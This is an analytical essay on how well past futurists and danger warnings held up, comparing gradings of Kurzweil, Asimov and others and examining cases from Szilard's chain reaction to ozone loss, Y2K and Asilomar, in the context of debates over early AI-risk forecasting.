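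Asimov and Clarke got about half of their predictions right at horizons of thirty years or more, and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky (2022), *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, called this record "fine". Arb's own summary, in Leech (2022), *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, was that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964, for example, that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and photographs as well as to see the person they were calling. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were like his claim that there would be no time travel.

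In the same year the software engineer Dan Luu came to a much less favourable conclusion. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that many of them wrote too vaguely, or about dates too far off, for him to grade. Three had made enough checkable predictions. He scored Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%. (Kaku's score covers roughly the first half of his 1997 book *Visions*.)

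Asimov and Clarke did several times better at longer range, even though most of these predictions were for dates within about twenty years. Part of the gap comes from Luu's stricter grading. He grades predictions as written, so every part has to come true by the stated date and near misses count as wrong. Karnofsky excluded near misses, along with ambiguous cases. Luu would also have excluded some of the predictions Arb counted as successes, such as a claim that something "may well" happen, because it could not have been shown to be false.

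One of Luu's examples illustrates how much the grading rule matters. In 2004 Steve Yegge, a programmer who worked at Amazon and Google, made nine predictions about computing. Luu gives him 4.5 out of 9 (50%) for the predictions as written, but 7 or 8 (more than 75%) if a prediction only has to get the direction of change right.

The rule can't explain the whole gap, since Luu accepts that the three novelists would still do significantly better than his futurists if near misses counted against them. The rest probably comes from how Luu and Karnofsky chose their forecasters, as neither group is a fair sample of people who think about the future. People tend to get onto a list of famous futurists by making bold predictions. Karnofsky's choice may instead favor people whose predictions held up better because, as one of his readers suggested, science fiction writers may be more likely to become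 classics if the futures they imagined don't come to look ridiculous.

Karnofsky argues that even if long-range forecasts are only as good as Asimov's, or even Heinlein's, nobody can dismiss a forecast of enormous change just because it is long-range. He adds that the novelists were guessing casually, whereas people forecasting advanced AI today weigh evidence and state probabilities. Luu replies that a probability adds nothing if the numbers behind it are guesses. This objection doesn't affect Karnofsky's first point, but that point only removes a reason to ignore such forecasts and gives no reason to believe any of them.

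### Kurzweil by four gradings

Kurzweil's record best shows how much a forecaster's measured accuracy depends on who does the grading. He has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. In an article, Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, breaks that figure down into 115 correct predictions out of 147 and another 12 that were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, the figure is 78%. Both men had an interest in the result. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* notes that their enterprises, including nine-day executive courses at $15,000, depended on the credibility of Kurzweil's vision.

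Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, recruited volunteers through the forum LessWrong to grade the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 and 2019. Readers discussed the grades for 2009 under *Assessing Kurzweil the results*. The grades for 2019 were much worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists them as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

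| Grader | Predictions | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong and volunteers | 172 for 2009 | about 30%, or about half with "weakly true" |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 12%, or 24% with "weakly true" |
| Luu | 59 for dates up to 2019 | 7% |

Luu graded the predictions in the Wikipedia list that Diamandis's article cites and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7%. Counting three doubtful cases as correct raises this to 7 of 62, or 11%. The list has fewer than half as many predictions as the 147 behind the 86% figure, so Luu's percentages and the 86% describe different sets. Luu nevertheless thinks it extremely implausible that any full survey would reach 86%.

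Luu also thinks Armstrong's 12% is too high, because it is the share of all the volunteers' grades that were "true", not the share of predictions that came true. When he averaged the grades for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 (3%) came out nearest to "true". But the 3% is no better a summary than the 12%, because averaging pulls the results towards the middle whenever graders disagree. By the same method, only 32 predictions (30%) come out nearest to "false", although more than half of the individual grades were "false".

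Luu also objects that the volunteers could skip predictions. This matters less for the 2019 predictions, where 24 of the 34 volunteers graded all 105, than for the 2009 ones, where Armstrong graded everything but only one other person graded at least half. Judging by the volunteers' grades, roughly a quarter of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were at least partly right and two-thirds were wrong or mostly wrong. That success rate is far below what Kurzweil claims for himself but well above Luu's figure of 7%.

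### Why graders disagree about the same prediction

Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, but that privacy would still be a major issue because databases would record practically every move a person made. Armstrong's volunteers gave this the second-best average grade of all 105 predictions. Luu marked the corresponding item wrong because his version included the claim that monitoring of public places and workplaces would be ubiquitous, which he found true only of some public spaces in some countries. Someone has to divide a book into separate predictions before anyone can grade it, and in this case the result depended on how that was done.

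Luu also marked Kurzweil wrong for saying that neural networks and genetic algorithms would both be in wide use by 2019. (Genetic algorithms improve a solution by repeatedly varying it and keeping the best versions.) Neural networks were in very wide use by then, but Luu's rule requires both halves to be true. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil the results* remarked that people in 1999 would have dismissed even the half about neural networks. If so, marking the whole prediction wrong overlooks one of Kurzweil's more valuable claims.

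Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to grade. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years. Arb marked this wrong, and a reader of Karnofsky's post objected that Sputnik went up eight years after the prediction. Arb's data collector replied that the passage was about old people moving to the Moon for their health. After finding the book, the reader agreed that the context favoured Arb's interpretation. The reader also challenged the grade for Heinlein's prediction that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a continent-wide radar net. Arb had marked it right, partly because of autopilots. After the objection, Arb changed the grade to ambiguous, though the reader still thought the prediction was wrong.

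Other disputes are about dates. Kurzweil expected that by the early 2000s there would be telephones that translate and machines that transcribe speech for deaf people. Luu marked both predictions wrong because the technologies hardly worked in 2010. In 2020 the reader who made the remark about neural networks also wrote that several of Kurzweil's software predictions had come true only in the previous few years. A forecaster whose dates were always ten years too early would have a hit rate near zero but still be very useful, since readers could add ten years to each date.

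However, that correction doesn't work if the delay keeps growing. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 his deadline for this was 2029. It had slipped by 18 years in 15 years, so it was no nearer in 2016 than in 2001.

Graders still disagree when they are given the same instructions. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had a language model extract the predictions from an article by Asimov and grade them on Arb's scale. The model and Arb gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions that both had picked out. Ten is a small sample, but if about three grades in ten depend on the grader, a difference of ten or twenty points between two forecasters may not mean much.

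### How hard were the predictions?

A hit rate means little without some measure of how difficult the predictions were. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first claim false and the second true, a hit rate of 50%. Someone who expected no change in roads would have been right about both.

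Suppose two forecasters each make ten predictions. Informed people at the time would have given each of the first forecaster's predictions a 90% chance of coming true, and each of the second's a 10% chance. Eight of the first forecaster's predictions come true, and three of the second's. The first forecaster's hit rate is 80%, but that is slightly worse than the nine successes informed people would have expected. They would have expected only one success from the second forecaster, who got three times as many despite a hit rate of 30%. The second forecaster is therefore the better one to ask about surprises, though the result might be luck, since someone with no special insight would get three or more of those predictions right about 7% of the time.

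The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his bets about the future, a record helped by easy questions. According to Luu, Caplan mostly waits for people to say something rash and then bets against them. This is a good way to expose overconfidence, but someone who used only this method would never predict a big change until it was already very likely.

Counting related predictions separately can also distort a forecaster's hit rate. Someone who expects computers to keep improving could make a single prediction or twenty, covering laptops, supercomputers, watches and so on. The twenty would mostly succeed or fail together, so twenty failures may reflect a single mistake. Many of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019 concern virtual reality, and his hit rate would be higher if they counted as one.

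None of the gradings of Kahn and Wiener, the novelists or Kurzweil has a proper baseline. For Kahn and Wiener, Muehlhauser would have liked a 1960s poll of experts estimating the chance of each of the 100 innovations. Arb's difficulty ratings are the best substitute, but the raters already knew the outcomes, and predictions that came true can easily seem obvious in hindsight. A reader of Armstrong's results proposed asking non-experts to mark which of Kurzweil's new predictions they believed, then waiting ten years. Another reader remembered doing this in high school with Kurzweil's 1999 book, but did not have the marked copy at hand.

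A small study that Kott and Perconti describe comes closer to having a baseline. In 1981 a group of forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care over the next thirty years, and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. They were right about 13. Coin tosses would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something, although doing better than chance is a low standard.

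Several of these forecasters were mostly wrong, but without a baseline that isn't much of a criticism. Most inventions that people can imagine never appear, so someone who got 45% of a list of specific inventions right might have known a great deal. Kahn and Wiener's real fault was expecting to get 90% right. Kurzweil's 7% hit rate might be forgivable if the hits included some of his wildest claims, but Luu found that they tended to be dull, such as the predictions that the world economy would not have collapsed and that cochlear implants would be in wide use.

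### What the better forecasters had in common

Luu found that the worst forecasters applied one or two big ideas to everything. Kurzweil's was accelerating progress and Kaku's was quantum mechanics. These forecasters tended to know each subject only superficially and didn't seriously examine their past mistakes. Those who did well knew their subjects in detail and were self-critical. Yegge, for example, scored his own predictions lower than Luu did.

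Around 2000, Kurzweil fitted a curve to the past performance of computers and concluded that the rate of growth would itself increase. Luu, who followed the industry at the time, says chip engineers widely expected both the recent burst of progress and the usual gains from smaller transistors to end. This was so well known that undergraduates learned it in class. Kurzweil extrapolated the curve without examining what produced it, which is the mistake Popper warned about when he distinguished trends from laws.

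A relevant background or a study of other people's mistakes doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. Kaku, a physicist who had interviewed more than 150 scientists and dismissed Kurzweil's predictions as preposterous, had the lowest score of the three. The physicist Gerard O'Neill noticed that earlier futurists had underestimated how quickly spaceflight would develop. In 1981 he corrected for this by predicting many space colonies by about 2010, but none existed by then.

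Luu's evidence about the successful forecasters is weaker than his evidence about the failures. Everyone he graded from Wikipedia's list had a poor record, so he searched his memory for better forecasters and may have picked people who were lucky. He answers that Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him. But most of Yegge's predictions were about his own industry over the next five to ten years. Luu also admires memos that Microsoft's leaders wrote in the 1990s, which foresaw that the web browser could become more important than any operating system. A decade later Steve Ballmer, with information at least as good, said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

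If detailed knowledge does make forecasts more accurate, that supports the sceptics' case against early speculation. Yegge and the Microsoft executives were describing the next stage of something they worked on every day. Nobody had such knowledge of superhuman machines in 1965 or 1993, because none existed.

### Feasibility, timing and use

Muehlhauser had earlier read many old predictions and described his impressions in *Futurism's Track Record*. He thinks educated opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will be technically possible. Futurists who respect known physics do far better, he thinks, but tend to expect things too soon. In his view, they are no better than anyone else at foreseeing a technology's social consequences or which products people will want to buy. He calls these impressions because nobody had carried out a systematic survey.

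The scored studies mostly fit this. Forecasters did well when Kott and Perconti checked whether a working system existed by 2020, but badly when Fye and colleagues checked whether it had arrived near a given year. The two studies used different forecasts, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the pattern holds, futurists have tended to be right about claims like the possibility of superhuman machines, and wrong about claims like Kurzweil's date of 2045 or any description of daily life afterwards.

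The pattern may also explain why forecasts about computers did best in Albright's study even though Kurzweil, who wrote mostly about computers, did badly. Kahn and Wiener predicted that businesses would use computers everywhere, while Kurzweil often predicted that something new would replace something old. Luu accepts that by 2009 people could give a computer spoken commands, as Kurzweil had predicted, though this worked poorly. But Kurzweil was wrong that speech and gestures would replace keyboards by 2019. To get that right, he would have needed to know what people preferred as well as what machines could do.

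Dixon made a similar mistake in 1998. He correctly expected telephone lines to keep getting cheaper, and concluded that by 2005 people would have many of them at home. He also expected mobile phones and digital technology to spread even faster than they did, which should have made him doubt that people would need so many lines.

A reader of *Futurism's Track Record* gave airships as an older example. People had the idea in the late seventeenth century, and a prototype flew in the mid-nineteenth, so those who thought airships possible were right. Many writers also predicted that airships would capture cities and sink navies. According to this reader, nearly all of these writers were wrong, because an airship's uses depend on details such as the strength of its frame and its wind resistance, which nobody could work out in advance.

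Developments that forecasters missed entirely are harder to count. Another reader thought missing the home computer and the web was worse than expecting too much of some other invention. Someone replied that the science fiction writer Murray Leinster had described networked home computers and something like a search engine in a 1946 story. But magazines published so many varied stories that someone looking back can find one to match almost any invention. A reader in 1946 could not have known that Leinster's was the one to take seriously.

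## What past warnings of danger got right, got wrong and left out

Hit rates are a poor way to judge warnings, because a warning may lead people to prevent the disaster, and a tally of warnings leaves out disasters that nobody foresaw. Testing the charge that early thinkers warn of the wrong dangers and miss the real ones requires checking, case by case, what people claimed, what evidence they had, and what happened.

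In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to develop an objection to MIRI's own work. The objection was that even if AI is fairly likely to arrive later this century, it is hard to see how anyone could know what to do about it so far ahead. It rested on the claim that people can rarely steer a particular distant event by targeted action, because the action may have no lasting effect, miss its target or backfire. *Can we know what to do about AI?*, the post that opened the project, lists eleven possible test cases, several of which were warnings.

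### Atomic weapons

H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. He had read the chemist Frederick Soddy on how much energy radium contains and how slowly it is released, and he supposed that someone would learn to release it quickly. In the novel this happens in 1933, and nations drop atomic bombs on one another in 1956. The United States dropped real ones on Japan in 1945, so Wells, writing more than 40 years before his imagined war, set the date 11 years too late. He was also wrong about how the bombs would behave, since his keep exploding for weeks, and about politics, since his survivors set up a world government.

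This story deserves more attention than Leinster's lucky one about home computers, because the physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good evidence, since experimenters could break up nuclei by firing particles at them, but nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of a way round the problem. If one neutron could make a nucleus release two, those two could release four, and nobody would need to fire any more. After 80 doublings the reaction would involve about 1.2 × 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

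Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934. By 1936, according to AI Impacts, he had persuaded the British military to keep the patent secret. But he did not know which element would sustain the reaction. In December 1938 he told the Admiralty that secrecy no longer seemed necessary, the same month chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium.

Sinick thought the case unimpressive because it was obvious that anything releasing a huge amount of energy could serve as a weapon, and that a Jewish refugee wouldn't want the Nazis to have it. But Rutherford's speech shows that the possibility of the chain reaction was far from obvious. Katja Grace later studied the case at length. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she credits Szilard with predicting that a chain reaction was possible, that it could make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs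 could be critical in the conflict with Germany.

Grace is not sure that Szilard's foresight changed much. His patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military in it. He did persuade colleagues to withhold sensitive results, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published a paper that led several governments to start weapons programmes. Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German programme, but it fell far behind for other reasons. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* says the letter he persuaded Einstein to send President Roosevelt in August 1939 eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Grace finds that the committee Roosevelt set up in response does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of American work. Her account fits the dates better, since the large American effort began more than two years after the letter, when British scientists had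 reported that a bomb was feasible.

### Right about nature, wrong about people

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm if the air contained more carbon dioxide. He found that temperature rises with the logarithm of the concentration, so every doubling adds the same number of degrees. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013), the published emails of the MIRI project, notes that scientists still use this relationship. Arrhenius first estimated that a doubling would add 5 to 6°C, then lowered the figure to about 4°C in 1908. The best estimate today is 3°C. Muehlhauser quotes an old draft of his own that puts Arrhenius within 2°C of the truth. The 1908 figure is that close to today's estimate, but the first was 2 to 3°C above it.

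Arrhenius badly underestimated how much coal and oil people would burn. He first expected a significant rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide to take millennia, and later centuries, but the concentration has risen by more than 40% since 1896. He also welcomed the warming because he expected milder weather in cold countries and larger harvests. MIRI points out that if people had believed him and burned fuel faster to help others, they would probably have done harm.

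Other scientists at the time did no better. Knut Ångström argued that extra carbon dioxide would not change the temperature, and many later assumed that the oceans would absorb it. Sinick took the case as evidence that predicting the distant future isn't useful, since people largely ignored Arrhenius where he was right and would have done damage by acting on his views where he was wrong. That seems a reasonable conclusion about his advice, but his equation became useful once other people could measure the gas.

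In the magazine article *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann warned that technology was outgrowing the planet. Weapons could by then reach everywhere, and he thought the effects of other technologies would soon be just as hard to keep within borders. He mentioned that carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world slightly, but he worried more about deliberate control of the climate, which he expected within a few decades. For example, a country might darken the polar ice to warm itself, or cool a rival. He also thought energy might become almost free.

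Von Neumann expected energy to become free and countries to use the weather as a weapon of war, and neither has happened so far. He was right that the climate would become a source of conflict between countries, but he expected them to change it on purpose, and they have mostly changed it by accident. He thought that banning whole technologies would not work, so he recommended only patience, flexibility and intelligence, and it is hard to imagine what could refute that advice.

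### What *The Limits to Growth* claimed

In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues used a computer model that linked population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources. They concluded that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most likely result would be a sudden fall in population and industrial capacity.

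*The Limits to Growth* (1972) includes a table of how long known reserves would last if use kept growing. Reserves equal to *s* years of current use last ln(1 + *rs*)/*r* years if use grows at a rate *r* a year. For oil, *s* was 31 and *r* was 3.9%, which gives 20 years. The next column assumes five times the known reserves, which gives only 50 years. The book used the table to show how little extra reserves help against exponential growth. It did not claim that 20 years was the right answer, though critics often accuse it of predicting that oil would run out by 1992.

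Sinick made a similar mistake about the book. In June 2013 he told Muehlhauser that the authors, the oldest of whom was about 31, had been too inexperienced to have much chance of success. He also thought they had overlooked the obvious point that people can replace one resource with another, and he was ready to call the investigation complete. Muehlhauser asked whether the analysis had gone wrong, and two weeks later Sinick had read most of the book. He found a long discussion of substitution and carefully qualified claims, and decided that both critics and admirers had misrepresented it. MIRI's summary is that the book makes no significant predictions that turned out wrong.

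This is weaker praise than it sounds, because the main claim of *The Limits to Growth* is conditional and runs to 2100. In 2008 Graham Turner compared the model with three decades of data and found that they fitted the scenario of unchanged growth, which ends in collapse. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found the closest fit with two scenarios, one that ends in collapse and one in which new technology softens the decline. The scenarios look much alike until about 2020, so neither comparison can show which scenario the world will follow. Sinick's friend Vipul Naik noted that modellers can be cautious about the next few decades and bold about what follows, in which case early success is weak evidence for the bold part.

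### Famines and grey goo

The biologist Paul Ehrlich was much less careful. He opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. He also told a television interviewer that "the end will come" within fifteen years, a remark Sinick found in a magazine article. Famines in the 1970s, including those in Bangladesh and Cambodia, killed a few million people. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and food production per person has risen.

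Ehrlich had evidence for his warning. Population was growing faster than ever, and after two failed monsoons India depended on American grain. But he did not foresee how quickly farmers would adopt new varieties of wheat and rice. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

His warning did not cause this, since plant breeders had begun the work in Mexico in the 1940s and India was importing their seed in 1966, two years before the book. Fear of overpopulation did influence policy elsewhere. Sinick looked into China's one-child policy, which the government introduced around 1980, reportedly because it feared a shortage of resources. The number of children per woman had already fallen from 5.9 to 2.63 during the 1970s, and it has since fallen by only one more. Sinick weighed this further drop against human rights violations and a generation of men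 who would struggle to find wives. He guessed that the policy had done more harm than good, but thought further research would probably leave the question unclear.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described the danger of grey goo. He feared that tough, self-copying molecular machines could consume living things faster than anything could stop them. If each machine copied itself in 1,000 seconds, one machine would become about 68 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. In under two days, the machines would outweigh the Earth if they did not run out of material first. In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators, so nobody would be likely to make grey goo by accident, though someone might do so on purpose.

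Nobody has built such a replicator. The warning may still have had an effect, though probably not one Drexler wanted. Muehlhauser's rough impression is that public fear of nanotechnology made harmless research on new materials harder to fund, and that the researchers responded by shutting Drexler out of the American government's nanotechnology programme.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, repeated the warning in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He argued that engineered organisms, nanotechnology and intelligent robots were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because they could copy themselves and small groups could make them without rare materials or large factories. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research. The disasters he feared have not happened, but it is too early to call him wrong, because he did not expect computers powerful enough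 for human-level intelligence until about 2030.

We also learn little about a small risk from a period without a disaster. If a disaster had a 10% chance of happening each year, a run of 26 years without one would occur only about 6% of the time. At 0.1% a year, such a run would occur 97% of the time. We learn nothing about grey goo from this calculation, because the risk does not begin until somebody can build a replicator.

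### Harms that nobody named

Engineers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as a safe replacement for flammable or toxic refrigerants. For more than forty years nobody warned that they would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. James Lovelock, who first measured the gases throughout the atmosphere, wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. A year later the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift unchanged up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone.

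CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, which is also why they last long enough to reach the ozone layer. In principle, a chemist could have asked in 1930 where such a stable gas would end up. But scientists worked out the relevant chemistry of the stratosphere much later, and the first to worry about man-made damage to ozone, around 1970, were thinking of exhaust from supersonic aircraft.

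After 1974, scientists still expected slow ozone losses spread over the globe, but in 1985 a British team reported that about a third of the ozone over its Antarctic station was disappearing every spring. The cause was reactions on the surface of ice clouds, which the models had left out.

Whether a harm counts as an omission depends on whose forecasts one searches. In his notes on a book by the forecaster Nate Silver, Sinick writes that nobody had considered the scenario of the 11 September 2001 attacks, even to reject it. But the novelist Tom Clancy had described an airliner being crashed into the US Capitol in a 1994 thriller. The damage refrigerators did to the ozone layer is a clearer omission, since there seems to be no earlier story that described it.

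Many other harms followed warnings that people ignored. A British factory inspector reported on the effects of asbestos dust in 1898, a century before Britain banned the material. The European Environment Agency published a volume of such cases in 2001, and edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions hundreds of thousands of deaths from a cancer that asbestos causes. These cases are evidence against the institutions that failed to act, but they don't support the claim that early warnings miss the real dangers.

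### When a warning may have prevented the harm

Silver calls some predictions self-cancelling. If doctors predict an epidemic and the authorities act on the warning and prevent it, the prediction looks false. Anyone whose predicted disaster didn't happen can claim the same, so the claim needs checking. One can ask whether the danger can be confirmed independently, whether people took precautions because of the warning, and what happened to those who took none. Ehrlich's warning fails the second test, because the seeds came before his book.

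The ozone warning passes the first two tests. Scientists confirmed the chemistry by measuring chlorine compounds inside the Antarctic hole, and governments agreed in 1987 to halve CFCs and in 1990 to phase them out. The ozone layer has begun to recover and should return to its 1980 state over Antarctica in about forty years. The agreement covered the whole planet, so there is no region without it to use as a comparison, but the chemistry is understood well enough to make the case convincing.

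The year 2000 problem is harder to judge. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might take the year 00 for 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in the 1970s, but most organisations ignored it until the 1990s. Anyone could confirm the fault by setting a computer's clock forward. Estimates of the worldwide cost of repairs start at about $300 billion. Very little went wrong when the date changed, though a laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and so misjudged their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

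Countries that did far less to prepare, such as Italy and Russia, also had little trouble. This suggests that the predictions of collapse were exaggerated and that organisations could have repaired many systems more cheaply after they failed. The repairs may still have been useful, because these countries used fewer computers and much of their software came from companies that had already fixed it. The fault was real, but nobody knows how much harm the repairs prevented.

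In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg had joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He planned to put the combined DNA into bacteria, but stopped when a colleague objected that they might spread cancer. In 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists to pause several kinds of recombinant DNA experiment, and everyone complied. The conference ended the pause and drew up safety rules. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls how little anyone there could know, and describes the discussion of benefits and hazards as locked up in "concentric circles of ignorance".

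*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) concludes that the dangers of recombinant DNA research were close to non-existent, so the precautions can't have averted them. Genes often move between species in nature, which nobody knew at the time. That conclusion does not cover deliberate misuse, which the organisers had excluded from the agenda. James Watson, who signed the call for a pause and then changed his mind, was closer to the truth about the dangers than Paul Berg. Still, someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of disaster can sensibly ask for a pause, and they are not proved wrong if no disaster happens.

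It is also unclear whether the rules would have worked if the danger had been real. Grace imagines that organisms escape from a laboratory once a month and that precautions halve the chance of escape. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm, but if it ends civilisation, they only delay the end by about a month. The weakened bacteria that scientists developed for safer experiments also proved hardier than the scientists had believed.

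The conference did improve general laboratory safety at a time when many people with no training in handling microbes were entering the field. Even so, Berg said in 1977 that speaking out had been right "in that time and place" but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to decide again, according to Distillations.

Asilomar is weaker evidence about early speculation than people often assume. Grace looked for signs that the participants were preparing for anything fifteen or more years away and found almost none. They were worried about experiments they could already do.

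### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Opponents of precaution often say that governments waste money on dangers that turn out not to exist. The European Environment Agency asked industry for examples while preparing its 2001 volume and received none it thought suitable. For the agency's next volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, all about health or the environment.

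Four cases met both criteria for a false alarm: regulators had acted to reduce the risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk wasn't real.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk created another | 6 |
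| False alarm | 4 |

The four warnings were that the artificial sweetener saccharin causes cancer in people, that irradiated food harms consumers, that a maize disease would return in 1971, which it did less severely than expected, and that an outbreak of swine flu in 1976 would become an epidemic. After the flu infected a dozen soldiers in New Jersey and killed one, President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country. Every new strain known until then had led to a major epidemic, and this one resembled the strain that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. The epidemic never came. About 40 million Americans had the vaccine before reports linked it to a rare nerve disease and the government stopped the programme.

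Ford's decision to fund the vaccine may have been reasonable given the information available. The 1957 flu had killed about 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country $7 billion, while Ford asked for $135 million, about 2% of that cost. Counting money alone, a 2% chance of a similar epidemic would have justified the vaccine if it prevented all the losses, and a 4% chance if it prevented half. The planners made a clearer mistake when they barely discussed the alternative of making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared.

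Four out of 88 is under 5%, but the 88 are complaints about warnings, and nobody knows how many warnings there were in total, so we can't calculate what share of warnings are false. The study also can't support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are rarer than ignored warnings, because the agency had chosen its earlier cases on the basis that they were ignored warnings.

Hansen and Tickner's definition also leaves out false warnings that regulators sensibly rejected, including the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Dropping the 32 undecided cases and counting all 11 unregulated ones as false raises the share of false warnings to 15 out of 56, or 27%. That is too high, because one of the 11 is a contraceptive device that did injure women. But some of the 28 "real" risks are doubtful too, including the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which food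 regulators generally consider safe. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

The study is better evidence about the people who complain of false alarms. They had good reason to choose their strongest examples, yet their lists of supposed false alarms included ozone loss, global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Someone who believes that most past warnings were false may have got that belief from lists like these.

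### Which warnings people remember

The cases in MIRI's project have a similar problem. When Sinick, writing as JonahS (2013), asked for comments on the list, the researcher Carl Shulman replied that many of the cases are famous because the predictions were prescient or had a large effect. He wrote that the proportion of successes among them is therefore "almost meaningless", although systematic differences between the successes and the failures could be interesting. Sinick thought "meaningless" was too strong and said he was not simply counting.

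A made-up example shows how much selective memory could distort the record of past warnings. Suppose people have made 1,000 warnings and 100 of them, or 10%, came true. If historians remember half of the true ones and 2% of the false ones, they remember 50 successes and 18 failures, so 74% of the warnings look right. If they prefer stories about foolish prophets and remember 2% of the true ones and half of the false ones, they remember 2 successes and 450 failures, so fewer than 1% look right. The bias could run in either direction, since Szilard probably appears in lists of past warnings because of the bomb, and Ehrlich because of the famines that didn't come.

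Sinick's remaining cases show how hard it is to learn anything definite. An economist told GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that a think tank founded with Ford Foundation money had helped India recover from its financial crisis ten years later, a benefit worth trillions of dollars. Sinick could find no source to confirm the story. He also read about a 1975 study of nuclear reactors by Norman Rasmussen, which was more a reassurance than a warning. It estimated that damage to a reactor's core would occur once in 20,000 years of operation. The Three Mile Island accident happened after reactors had run for about 500 years in total. If the estimate was right, the chance of an accident by then was only 2.5%.

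This is weaker evidence against the study than it looks, because the study did not cover reactors of the Three Mile Island type. Hansen and Tickner also cite a much wider range from the study for an accident like Three Mile Island, from one in 250 years to one in 25,000 years. At the highest rate in that range, people should have expected two such accidents by then. The study also discussed tidal waves, long before one wrecked the Fukushima plant in 2011, but Sinick notes that a search through its 21 volumes could turn up a correct prediction of almost anything.

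MIRI published these findings after looking at only a few cases and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions. It judged that Norbert Wiener's warnings about automation looked naive in retrospect.

### Where the errors lay

Comparing successes with failures, as Shulman suggests, is more useful than counting them. The table leaves out the warnings that have not yet been proved right or wrong, which are von Neumann's about climate control and those of Drexler, Joy and *The Limits to Growth*.

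| Warning or forecast | Mechanism | Size | Date | What people would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | right | roughly right | far too late | wrong about emissions |
| Wells, 1914 | partly right | right | 11 years late | wrong about world government |
| Szilard, 1933–39 | right | right | right | overrated Germany's progress |
| Ehrlich, 1968 | partly right | far too large | wrong | wrong about farming |
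| Molina and Rowland, 1974 | right | too small over Antarctica | too late there | no clear forecast |
| Asilomar, 1975 | wrong | too large | no clear forecast | no clear forecast |
| Swine flu, 1976 | partly right | too large | wrong | no clear forecast |
| Year 2000 problem | right | probably too large | right | underrated easy repairs |

Only the Asilomar warning was mistaken about the basic way the harm would come about, so "mostly wrong" is a poor description of the mechanisms. Everyone in the table who made a clear forecast of how people would behave got at least part of it wrong, which fits Muehlhauser's impression that futurists are bad at predicting social consequences. Ehrlich identified a real problem, but his mistake about farmers was enough to make his forecast false.

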